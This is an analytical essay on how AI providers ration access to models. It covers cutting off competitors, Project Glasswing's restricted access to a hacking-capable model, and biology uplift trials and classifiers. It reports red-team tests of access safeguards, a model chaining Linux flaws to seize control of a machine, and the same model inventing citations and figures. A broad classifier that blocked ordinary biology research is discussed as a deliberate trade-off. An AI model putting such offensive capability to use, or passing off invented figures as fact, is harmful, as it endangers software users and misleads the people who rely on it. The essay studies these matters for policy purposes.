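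Henderson and Lemley's argument starts with copyright. American law grants copyright only for human authorship, so most text a model produces has no copyright for the provider to license. The provider can still sue for breach of contract. But federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would create similar rights, and courts may decide that these include claims enforcing a ban on reusing uncopyrighted text. Henderson and Lemley think that clauses against competition are legally weaker than clauses against harmful use.

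California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based, also restricts contracts that keep people out of a business. When such a clause is between two companies, the state's courts weigh its harm to competition against its benefits rather than automatically voiding it. A provider could probably defend a ban on copying its model more easily than a ban on building any competing product.

A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a student with a Claude account publishes 100,000 of Claude's answers, and a company that has never dealt with Anthropic trains a model on them. The student may have broken Anthropic's terms, but Anthropic could not sue the company for breach of contract. It would need another basis for a claim, such as theft of trade secrets, and it would be hard to argue that answers anyone can download are secret.

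Closing accounts is therefore the providers' main sanction. It works best against customers who use their real names and have built something that depends on the model. Windsurf could hardly have continued under a false name, whereas a company that only wants training data can try opening another account.

### The proposal to ban unjust discrimination

A Brookings proposal by Asad Ramzanali and Tom Wheeler would limit this power. Providers could not discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, cut off a customer for competing with them in other areas, or use customers' data to build copycat products. Ramzanali and Wheeler want Congress or the states to impose such rules. They compare AI models to railways and telephone networks, which had to serve customers without discrimination.

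There is some evidence that many companies depend on a few AI providers. Customers paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before. About nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a start-up programme, were building their businesses around AI, and nearly all of those depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The paper also cites earlier platforms. Internet providers blocked or slowed competing phone and video services, Amazon pushed independent sellers down its listings, and Google did the same to competitors in its search results. These companies mostly controlled how customers reached competing products and favoured their own. The comparison fits Anthropic and Windsurf well, since both sold coding tools and only Anthropic controlled Claude.

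The comparison with railways works less well for Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete to make the best model. Using a railway doesn't usually help a shipper build a better one, but an engineer can use Claude to help build a model to replace it. The proposal seems to allow for this, since it protects customers that compete "in other areas". Under such a rule, Anthropic could probably have refused to serve OpenAI but not Windsurf, at least while Windsurf was independent.

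Cursor is a harder case. Its new owner, SpaceX, competes with OpenAI in both models and programming tools, and one of SpaceX's companies had admitted to distilling OpenAI's models. Most people would accept that a supplier may drop a customer for breaking a contract, but it is less obviously fair to drop one because its new owner's other companies broke theirs, particularly if the customer has behaved well for four years. A regulator would have to decide how much proof of future misconduct a supplier needs for its refusal not to be "unjust".

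The proposed rule would be harder to apply to pricing than to outright refusal. Suppose a programmer's work each month uses $500 of Claude at API prices, and Anthropic offers the same work through Claude Code in a $200 subscription. A start-up paying API prices would have to charge $500 just to cover the cost of Claude, and would lose $300 a month on that customer if it matched Anthropic's price, even though Anthropic had not refused it service. A regulator would have to work out what Anthropic should charge its own product for using Claude. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint from small internet providers in 2009, reasoning that a company with no duty to sell to its rivals need not set prices that let them make a profit. European courts do treat such pricing as a possible abuse by a dominant company.

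A ban on slower or worse service would also be hard to enforce. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 only because the company disclosed it. A start-up whose answers got slightly worse could seldom prove that the provider had done so deliberately. Enforcement would require inspectors with access to the provider's systems, or at least a duty for providers to publish every such adjustment.

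Providers sometimes have to ration their service. The Pragmatic Engineer quotes Amodei as saying in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and got closer to eightyfold. A sensible version of the proposal would allow rationing but forbid a provider to decide whose service to cut based on whether they compete with it. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew nearly all its service from one programming tool. If it could meet only 80% of demand from such tools, it might instead give each of them 80% of what it had ordered.

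The part of the proposal about customers' data would matter even to companies that never lose access. An AI developer that asks Claude to repair its training code shows Anthropic how it trains its models. Dinneen and Vagle point out that Fable 5 is unavailable to organisations that don't let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic says it keeps the data for safety work and doesn't train on it. But its contract doesn't define training, and might allow it to build tests from customers' requests or draw general lessons from them. It is unclear whether any provider does this. If one did, the law would barely restrain it, and customers would find it very hard to find out.

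### Why a provider might refuse to help a rival

The main objection to the proposal is that a company shouldn't have to help a competitor overtake it. A provider may spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model and hope to earn the money back while it is ahead. If rivals can use the model to speed up their own research, they get part of the benefit while paying only to use it. Companies would then have less to gain from being first and might invest less.

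That reply is strongest when applied to frontier companies. Under open access, the leader gains no ground from a model that speeds up everyone's research equally, as in the earlier example of a three-month lead. The reply is much weaker for a start-up that builds a coding tool or a medical assistant. The start-up pays the listed price, brings in customers, and has no frontier model that could overtake anyone else's. Providers do lose sales if its product is better than theirs, but that doesn't justify weakening competition rules to protect them.

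A refusal also does less harm when the customer has alternatives. Cursor could bear OpenAI's threat because 95% of its traffic went to other models. The same threat from Anthropic might have done far more damage. Competition among providers protects customers quite well as long as several models are nearly equal and the providers don't all refuse the same people, but it would protect them poorly if one company pulled clearly ahead. Competition cases take so long that a law written after that happened could come too late for many of the start-ups it was meant to protect.

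### Treating giants, start-ups and universities differently

The case for letting a provider refuse service is strongest when the customer is a very large company that trains frontier models. Such a company can use its own models instead, and it has enough chips to gain the most from access. OpenAI still released GPT-5 after losing access to Claude. Even for these companies, an exception for benchmarking and safety tests is worth keeping, since a rival has the skill and the motive to find a model's faults. A provider should define the exception in its terms of service so that competitors know whether they qualify.

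A start-up needs more protection, but its status as an independent company can change quickly when a model developer wants to buy it, as happened with Windsurf and Cursor. If a rule protected small companies unconditionally, a large company could buy one and gain its right to use a rival's model. But letting providers cut off any start-up with a suspect buyer would make start-ups harder to sell and punish some of them for deals that never close.

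A compulsory notice period would avoid much of this. A provider could still leave eventually, but the customer would have time to find a substitute. If Windsurf had received the 76 days that OpenAI gave Cursor, it would have kept its access until 18 August 2025. By then OpenAI's bid for Windsurf had failed, which removed Anthropic's main reason for the cut-off. The provider could withhold new models during the notice period, as OpenAI did, so a hostile buyer would gain little from the delay.

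Universities mostly need clearer permission. A provider could state that academics may train models on its output for research, perhaps up to a certain model size. Good research practice often requires academics to publish those models, which lets frontier competitors download them too. If the model is small, the provider loses little, since a frontier competitor can usually train something better. A size limit would therefore protect most academic work while giving frontier competitors little that they want. It would do less for groups such as the one behind Olmo, which train and publish large models.

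## Early access to Claude Mythos for selected organisations

Anthropic has also withheld a model from nearly all its customers. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it did not plan to release it generally. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix security flaws in important software. Most of the companies it named were very large, and several train their own AI models.

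### How Anthropic chose the partners

Anthropic restricted Mythos because the model was unusually good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. Developers had patched the flaws in these examples by the time of the announcement, but a criminal with the same model could have found them first.

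Anthropic named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. The named partners included Google, which competes with Anthropic to make the best model, but not OpenAI.

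The partners were to use Mythos for defensive work and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the clearest account of its criteria, stating that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and, for most partners, could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, but neither announcement described a way for companies to apply.

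The list became more American again over the summer. After US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was open only to some vetted US organisations until October, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

### What the partners found and fixed

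In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

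Mozilla's result is probably the best evidence of what organisations without Mythos were missing, because Mozilla searched nearly the same program with both Mythos and Anthropic's next-best model. Some of the difference in results may come from Mozilla searching harder the second time.

Anthropic itself used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. But by late May the maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the lack of patches strange and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and saying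 "trust us". Anthropic said that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

In October the totals were much larger. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* counts over 9,300 patches, or about 7% of the flaws. These figures are rough because the 33 organisations that supplied them sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

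The least favourable count is in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings, which in early November listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, only 15 more fixes than in September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service.

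| Count | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers by May | 530 | 75 |
| Verified flaws found by partners and Anthropic, announced in October | about 134,500 | over 9,300 |
| All open-source findings in Anthropic's ledger in November | 37,966 | 217 |

The ledger makes the repair rate look worse than it was, because most of its findings are unverified. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the 5,500 findings that Anthropic had verified by October. The ledger also seems to omit some fixes, since Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. But when it launched a new security programme on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

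Early access helped organisations with their own engineers most, even though Anthropic gave much of the open-source world its findings for free. Mozilla could repair Firefox because it employs the browser's developers, while a volunteer who receives 20 reports from Anthropic may have only one free evening a week to check them.

### The case for a head start

Defenders and attackers can use the same model to find the same flaw. Suppose a company needs two months to find and patch the worst flaws in a browser. If everyone gets the model on the same day, criminals may have most of that time to attack the browser's users. Two months of early access would let the company patch those flaws before criminals get the model. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

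This reasoning also supports choosing large companies. A patch for Windows or Firefox protects hundreds of millions of people who never use Mythos, while a small firm with access can usually fix only its own code. If Anthropic could safely supervise only 50 organisations at first, Microsoft was a much better choice than a local software company.

The head start helps only with flaws that are fixed before attackers catch up. If the October figures are even roughly right, most flaws were still unfixed, although companies presumably fixed the worst ones first. A long list of known, unpatched flaws is also dangerous if it leaks.

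Garrity found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws he traced to Anthropic, and concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger. He may be right, but the number would also be low if developers patched the flaws before attackers found them.

### Who gained and who was left out

The Stimson Center, an American think tank, makes the main argument against Glasswing's approach in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It fears that restricting access gives a few companies and government agencies too much control over AI, and diverts money and attention from strengthening defences. It expected an open model to match Mythos's abilities within about a year, so the restriction would keep those abilities from attackers only briefly. It points out that while Washington was tightening control over models, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million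 from the budget of CISA, the agency that helps protect American networks. It concedes, however, that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

The charge of distraction applies more to the government than to Anthropic, since Glasswing was an attempt to strengthen defences. But Anthropic's budget supports part of the criticism. The company offered up to $100 million in credits for its own model and $4 million in donations, although people to check and repair flaws soon proved scarcer than ways to find them. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, partly for patching, but this fund also consists of Claude credits.

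Tanya Verma objects that selective access adds to the advantage of those already established. This could happen in the security industry. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, while their competitors Zscaler and SentinelOne were not, though either could have been among the organisations Anthropic didn't name. A bank choosing between two security suppliers might well prefer the one known to have Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the company began working with existing partners in August to build the model into their products. Other security companies could register their interest.

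Leicht is more concerned about countries. He notes that people in allied capitals saw only American corporations on the list of launch partners in April. He expects future models to go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that pass strict checks, while everyone else gets them through limited products. The agencies' interests may differ from everyone else's. For example, an agency that uses secret software flaws for spying would want to know, before anyone patches them, which ones a new model can find.

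The June expansion to more than 15 countries partly answered Leicht's complaint. Foreign users of Windows benefit from Microsoft's patches in any case, but those patches don't protect software that a country built for itself, such as a tax system. Leicht suggests that allied governments offer cheap energy to American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to models. Tanabe also wants governments to secure access through diplomacy.

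Harm from exclusion is difficult to show because a company can't count the flaws it never found. Mozilla's tenfold difference suggests that the loss could be large for an organisation with a strong security team, but it may have been small for others. Within three weeks, customers of a scanning product that ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7 had patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, so excluded companies still had useful tools. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that organisations with few resources would gain much from Glasswing. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, she also asks whether AI companies should set the terms of such partnerships and invite the members.

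### OpenAI's approach

A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI expanded a programme that relied more on checking identities than on choosing important organisations. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it promised thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on security work. The company said it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program*.

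OpenAI's approach gives a skilled researcher without a famous employer a better chance of getting access. It also requires the company to keep criminals out of a group of thousands, which is harder than supervising 50 organisations. OpenAI became more cautious with stronger models. AppSec Santa (2026), a site about software security, reports that OpenAI tightened access on 30 April. Leicht adds that the company gave GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was reportedly about as capable as Mythos, only a limited release.

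The two companies' methods have since become more alike. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security professionals less restricted versions of its weaker models. Organisations and individuals could then apply for one of three levels of access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic tested the safeguards for each level by asking Claude Opus 5.5 to plan and carry out simulated attacks, with 50 attempts per level.

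| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Target time for a decision | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Public access | Reviewing code, patching, finding flaws in one's own code | No application needed | None | 50 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | 2 days | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | 2 weeks | 0 of 50 |
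| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | No target | None expected |

The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) are much clearer than the April criteria. A small firm that tests clients' security can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and supplies a recent report or client reference. A tester who works alone cannot qualify, however skilled. Firms also need separate approval to use the models for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly. Large firms face the same rule, but it hurts a start-up more if its whole business is such a product.

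The rules also preserve an advantage for the original partners, who were invited in April. Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without new approval for the models they already use. New applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and that the level below is insufficient, and running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify.

### Whether the advantage ended in June

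Anthropic released the underlying model to the public as Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing began. This ended most of the partners' advantage in ordinary programming and research. The newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are also the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research by agents, a difference too small to matter to most scientists.

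Those 63 days could also have mattered for AI development, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all train models. If the best model made development 1.5 times as fast and a weaker one made it 1.3 times as fast, as in the earlier example, the partners would have gained about 12 days of ordinary progress on their competitors. Anthropic provided Mythos for security work, so the real gain was probably smaller.

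The advantage in cybersecurity lasted longer because Fable 5 blocked work that could help attackers as well as defenders. A security team outside Glasswing could ask Fable to review its code, but generally could not have it build a working attack to prove that a flaw was dangerous. From August, some business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code, list flaws and suggest patches, but they could not prompt the model themselves. This was close to the limited product Leicht had predicted for most users.

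Direct access to Mythos became much easier to get in October. Individuals who do offensive testing and firms that can't produce the required evidence are still the most disadvantaged.

### Investors, friends and commentators

Glasswing's partners were organisations. Individuals other than some open-source maintainers had no announced way to get Mythos until October. Anthropic's announcements list companies rather than people, so outsiders can't tell whether any investor or friend used the model privately. An online complaint that an AI company favours its friends is hard to check unless it includes the recipient, the model and the date.

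The evidence about corporate investors is better. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, were launch partners. They also run cloud services that a great deal of software depends on, so they would probably have been chosen under any reasonable rule. Their inclusion doesn't show that investors got special treatment, but Anthropic could have reduced suspicion by explaining how it handled the conflict of interest.

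For an individual investor, knowing about a model early may be worth more than using it. Fortune (2026) revealed that Mythos existed in March, after Anthropic accidentally made a draft blog post public. Shares in seven security companies, including the future partners CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, then fell 5% to 11%. Someone who had bet $1 million against these shares beforehand could have made roughly $50,000 to $110,000. There is no evidence here that anyone did, but the possibility shows why companies should record who knows about an unreleased model.

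Commentators sometimes get models early. Simon Willison, for example, disclosed in August 2025 that he had used GPT-5 for two weeks before its release. Early access lets a writer publish a detailed review on launch day, when interest is highest and competitors have only just started testing. The review may also be better, because two weeks is long enough to find faults that don't appear in a demonstration.

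The company decides who gets the next preview, so a writer who depends on launch-day reviews has a reason to avoid annoying it, even if it never threatens anyone. Readers can't see the criticism a reviewer chose to leave out. Writers can help by disclosing early access and any conditions attached to it, as Willison did with GPT-5. Companies could help more by inviting some known critics and continuing to invite them after bad reviews.

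### Price and scarce computing power

Mythos Preview's price would have excluded many people even without vetting. A task that used 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens cost $375, and the search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost about $20,000. Glasswing's free credits covered such costs for the chosen organisations, including some of the world's richest companies. If Anthropic had divided the full $100 million in credits equally among the first 50 or so organisations, each would have received about $2 million.

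Prices have since fallen. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the same task now costs $120. Most professionals can afford that, but it is still discouraging for a volunteer who wants to scan a large project repeatedly. The verification programme also requires a paid plan.

Leicht thinks a shortage of chips would make access selective even if nobody feared misuse. Each additional Mythos user needs chips that could be serving someone else, whereas a software company can sell another licence at almost no cost. He expects the US government to favour American customers during a shortage, or competition to push prices up until only the firms that profit most from AI can pay. He therefore wants many more data centres, in the US and abroad. These would help with price and rationing, but researchers who fail the security checks would still be excluded.

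### What fair criteria would look like

The number of people an attack could affect is a sensible first criterion, but used alone it favours large organisations. A water company that serves 200,000 people would fall far below 100 million, yet an attack on it could kill people. A provider should also consider how severe the harm would be and whether the applicant has the staff to fix the flaws it finds. If it doesn't, money for engineers would help more than credits.

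Applicants with similar needs should get similar treatment whether or not they invest in the provider, compete with it or buy a lot from it. Outsiders can check this only if the provider publishes its rules, the number of applications it rejects and, where security doesn't require secrecy, the names of those it accepts. The October rules partly meet these standards. However, a rejected applicant can only reapply to Anthropic after seven days, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

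An independent body could hear appeals and make the most contested choices. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing. The body could start by reviewing the original partners under the rules that now apply to everyone else.

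## Biology: the evidence of danger and the vetting of researchers

A software company can often patch a flaw within days of an attack, but a new disease takes far longer to stop and can spread well beyond its first victims. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, a much broader restriction than the one on cybersecurity. Anthropic and OpenAI now reserve their strongest biology models for scientists at institutions the companies have vetted. Whether that is reasonable depends on who could do harm with such a model and how much it would help them.

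### Known weapons and new ones

In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) defines two levels of danger, CB-1 and CB-2 (for "chemical and biological"). A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the world's few leading specialists, whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons, so that a well-resourced team could develop one without recruiting such a specialist.

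Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model, although it says nobody can be fully confident of this. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this decision was much less clear than for earlier models. Its evidence suggests that Mythos 5 is too weak at producing new ideas and recovering from serious mistakes to replace most world-class experts. But Anthropic thinks the model may now be able to replace them in a few areas, and that it can probably speed up an expert team and materially improve the team's chances of success.

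An actor's wealth matters a great deal for CB-2. Suppose a project has six stages and fails unless all six succeed. One stage needs a rare expert, and a team without one has a 10% chance of getting through it, or 50% with a model's help. Neither of the two teams compared here has the expert. A rich team with a laboratory and experienced staff has a 90% chance at each of the other five stages, so the model raises its overall chance from about 6% to 30%. A poor team has a 20% chance at each of those stages, so its overall chance rises from 0.003% to 0.016%. The model makes both teams five times as likely to succeed, but only the rich one becomes a serious threat.

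A drug company gains from the model for the same reason. It already has the laboratory, the staff and the money, but often lacks one kind of expertise. The customers who could do the most good with a strong biology model therefore closely resemble the teams that worry Anthropic most.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

CB-1 concerns people with a basic scientific education, and one large experiment has tested how much AI helps such people in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers, mainly from a group called Active Site, randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the best models that Anthropic,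 Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off.

For eight weeks, both groups worked in a laboratory for four hours a day. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals and equipment but no instructions. The judges didn't know which group had produced which results.

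The main measure was whether participants finished the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for AI users' likelihood of success ranges from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times it. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial expecting success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

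The smaller measures favoured AI somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants kept human cells alive and growing to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, 21 of which were reached by a larger share of the AI group. After seeing how few people had finished, they combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore the best guess, and a very large one is unlikely for these people and these models.

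Part of the explanation may be that laboratory work involves skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI users' confidence in their models fell between the second week and the last, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

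Participants in the trial could use the models only during sessions, couldn't study at home, and had to stop after eight weeks, which probably made AI look less useful than it would be to a determined attacker. But the work was also easier than in real life, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and the newest models they tested were more than a year old by December 2026.

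Even so, this is far better evidence than most studies in the field. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, had 57 participants and used only computer-based tasks, and 47 of the participants typically did a single task each. Industry funding also makes the Active Site result more believable, if anything. One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies through which Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study. The trial did not find large uplift, which would have supported Anthropic's case for its safeguards.

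### Anthropic's own trials

Anthropic had run a much smaller laboratory experiment in 2024, which its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes as a pilot with eight people and fairly basic procedures. The company saw no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so there was little room for Claude to improve the results. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many people suppose. In the later trial, beginners found growing cells easier than the researchers had expected, but most failed at the harder tasks.

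Trials of written plans gave more worrying results. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet group and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, had found no significant difference. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who had basic training to acquire such a weapon.

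For Mythos 5, Anthropic mostly tested people with more expertise. In one trial, five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled AI user, tried to plan a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In another trial, seven PhD chemists used the model on a problem involving new chemical agents, while three had only the internet. The chemists with Mythos 5 did significantly better, though the comparison group was tiny.

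| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pilot, 2024 | 8 people, basic procedures | Internet only | No sign of uplift |
| Written plans, Claude Opus 4 | Non-experts, up to two days | Internet only | Much higher scores and fewer critical mistakes |
| Active Site laboratory trial, 2025 | 153 beginners, eight weeks | Internet only | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
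| Biological attack plans, Mythos 5 | Five teams of three | None described | Moderate to high uplift, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Chemical plans, Mythos 5 | Seven chemists with PhDs | Three chemists with internet only | Significant uplift |
| Defending a crop, Mythos 5 | Six biologists, each with an AI specialist | Specialists against generalists, all with the model | Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

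Anthropic's strongest evidence about CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three were plant disease specialists, two of them among the world's leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts ranked two of the three generalist teams above all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. They also estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

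Anthropic concludes that access to Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that explanation, since generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five if the two kinds of team were equally good. But six teams are too few to rule out a fairly large remaining advantage for specialists. No team worked without the model, so Anthropic had to assume that the specialists would have won without it. The 72.5-day figure is the graders' guess about work that nobody did.

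### Why experts may gain more than beginners

We can't infer much about a well-funded team from the disappointing result for beginners. Mythos 5 often makes mistakes that only a trained person would notice. Anthropic's testers found invented citations, arithmetic errors and plans so optimistic that reviewers repeatedly forced the model to withdraw them. It stated made-up numbers as confidently as ones it had looked up. A beginner may lose weeks by trusting such an answer, while an expert may spot the error in a minute and keep the good parts. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that users with more expertise got more out of the model. Hong and colleagues suggest that expertise also explains why their result differs from reports of AI helping trained researchers.

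A rich organisation also faces different obstacles. Many participants in the Active Site trial struggled with the practical work, but a rich organisation can employ people who have done it for years. If it lacks an unusual combination of theoretical knowledge, a model that only produces text could supply it.

High scores on biology tests don't settle how much a model would help either beginners or experts. Mythos 5 got 56% on a set of difficult virology questions on which experts averaged 22%. Claude had already overtaken the experts on this test by September 2025, yet models of that generation barely helped beginners finish laboratory work. Tests of design ability seem more relevant to experts. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has an unpublished RNA problem that 57 people from the field have attempted. Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of those people at predicting how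 sequences would behave. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind, its model for biologists, scored above the 95th percentile on a Dyno test of the same kind, though OpenAI counted only the best of ten attempts. Anthropic says success at this task is necessary but not sufficient for designing dangerous sequences.

There is some physical evidence that the models' designs work, at least for medicine. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 designed proteins meant to attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations made and tested the designs, and nearly half attached, compared with the 10–15% that is typical today. The model used existing design software, and a skilled human team with the same software might also beat the typical rate. Still, laboratory results are better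 evidence that a plan works than high ratings from a panel of graders.

Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 in this area but still short of CB-2. The evidence for serious danger from expert teams is of a weaker kind than the evidence about beginners, because it comes from small exercises on paper that Anthropic designed and largely reported itself, but it points to a bigger effect. Nobody could ethically run a large randomised trial of experts making new weapons, so a provider that waited for one would never get it.

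Evidence of actual misuse is even harder to judge. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a September 2026 Reuters story carried by Business Standard, mentions that Anthropic had found examples in which its systems could have been used toward developing biological weapons, and that some people were sceptical.

### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic's recent models, including the Opus models, already had a fairly narrow classifier that blocked clearly harmful requests about chemistry and biology. For Fable 5, Anthropic added a much broader one to restrict frontier research in biology, mainly because it was worried about CB-2. An expert team that wanted a new weapon would ask professional questions, and many of them would sound like a vaccine researcher's. To stop such a team, the broad classifier therefore has to block a lot of ordinary professional research too.

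Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes a victim's blood pressure collapse. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. In both cases, the first steps would look alarming to someone who didn't know their purpose.

At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz calls the range of biology questions that sent users to the weaker model "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic had expected to frustrate legitimate users. It argues that the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier, which would have been bad for the great majority of users, who never ask about biology.

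On 7 August, two months after the launch, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It had rewritten its rules on which subjects were permitted or restricted, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and trained a new classifier on examples based on those rules. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. A patient could now ask Fable 5 to explain a blood test, a pupil could ask how cells divide, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

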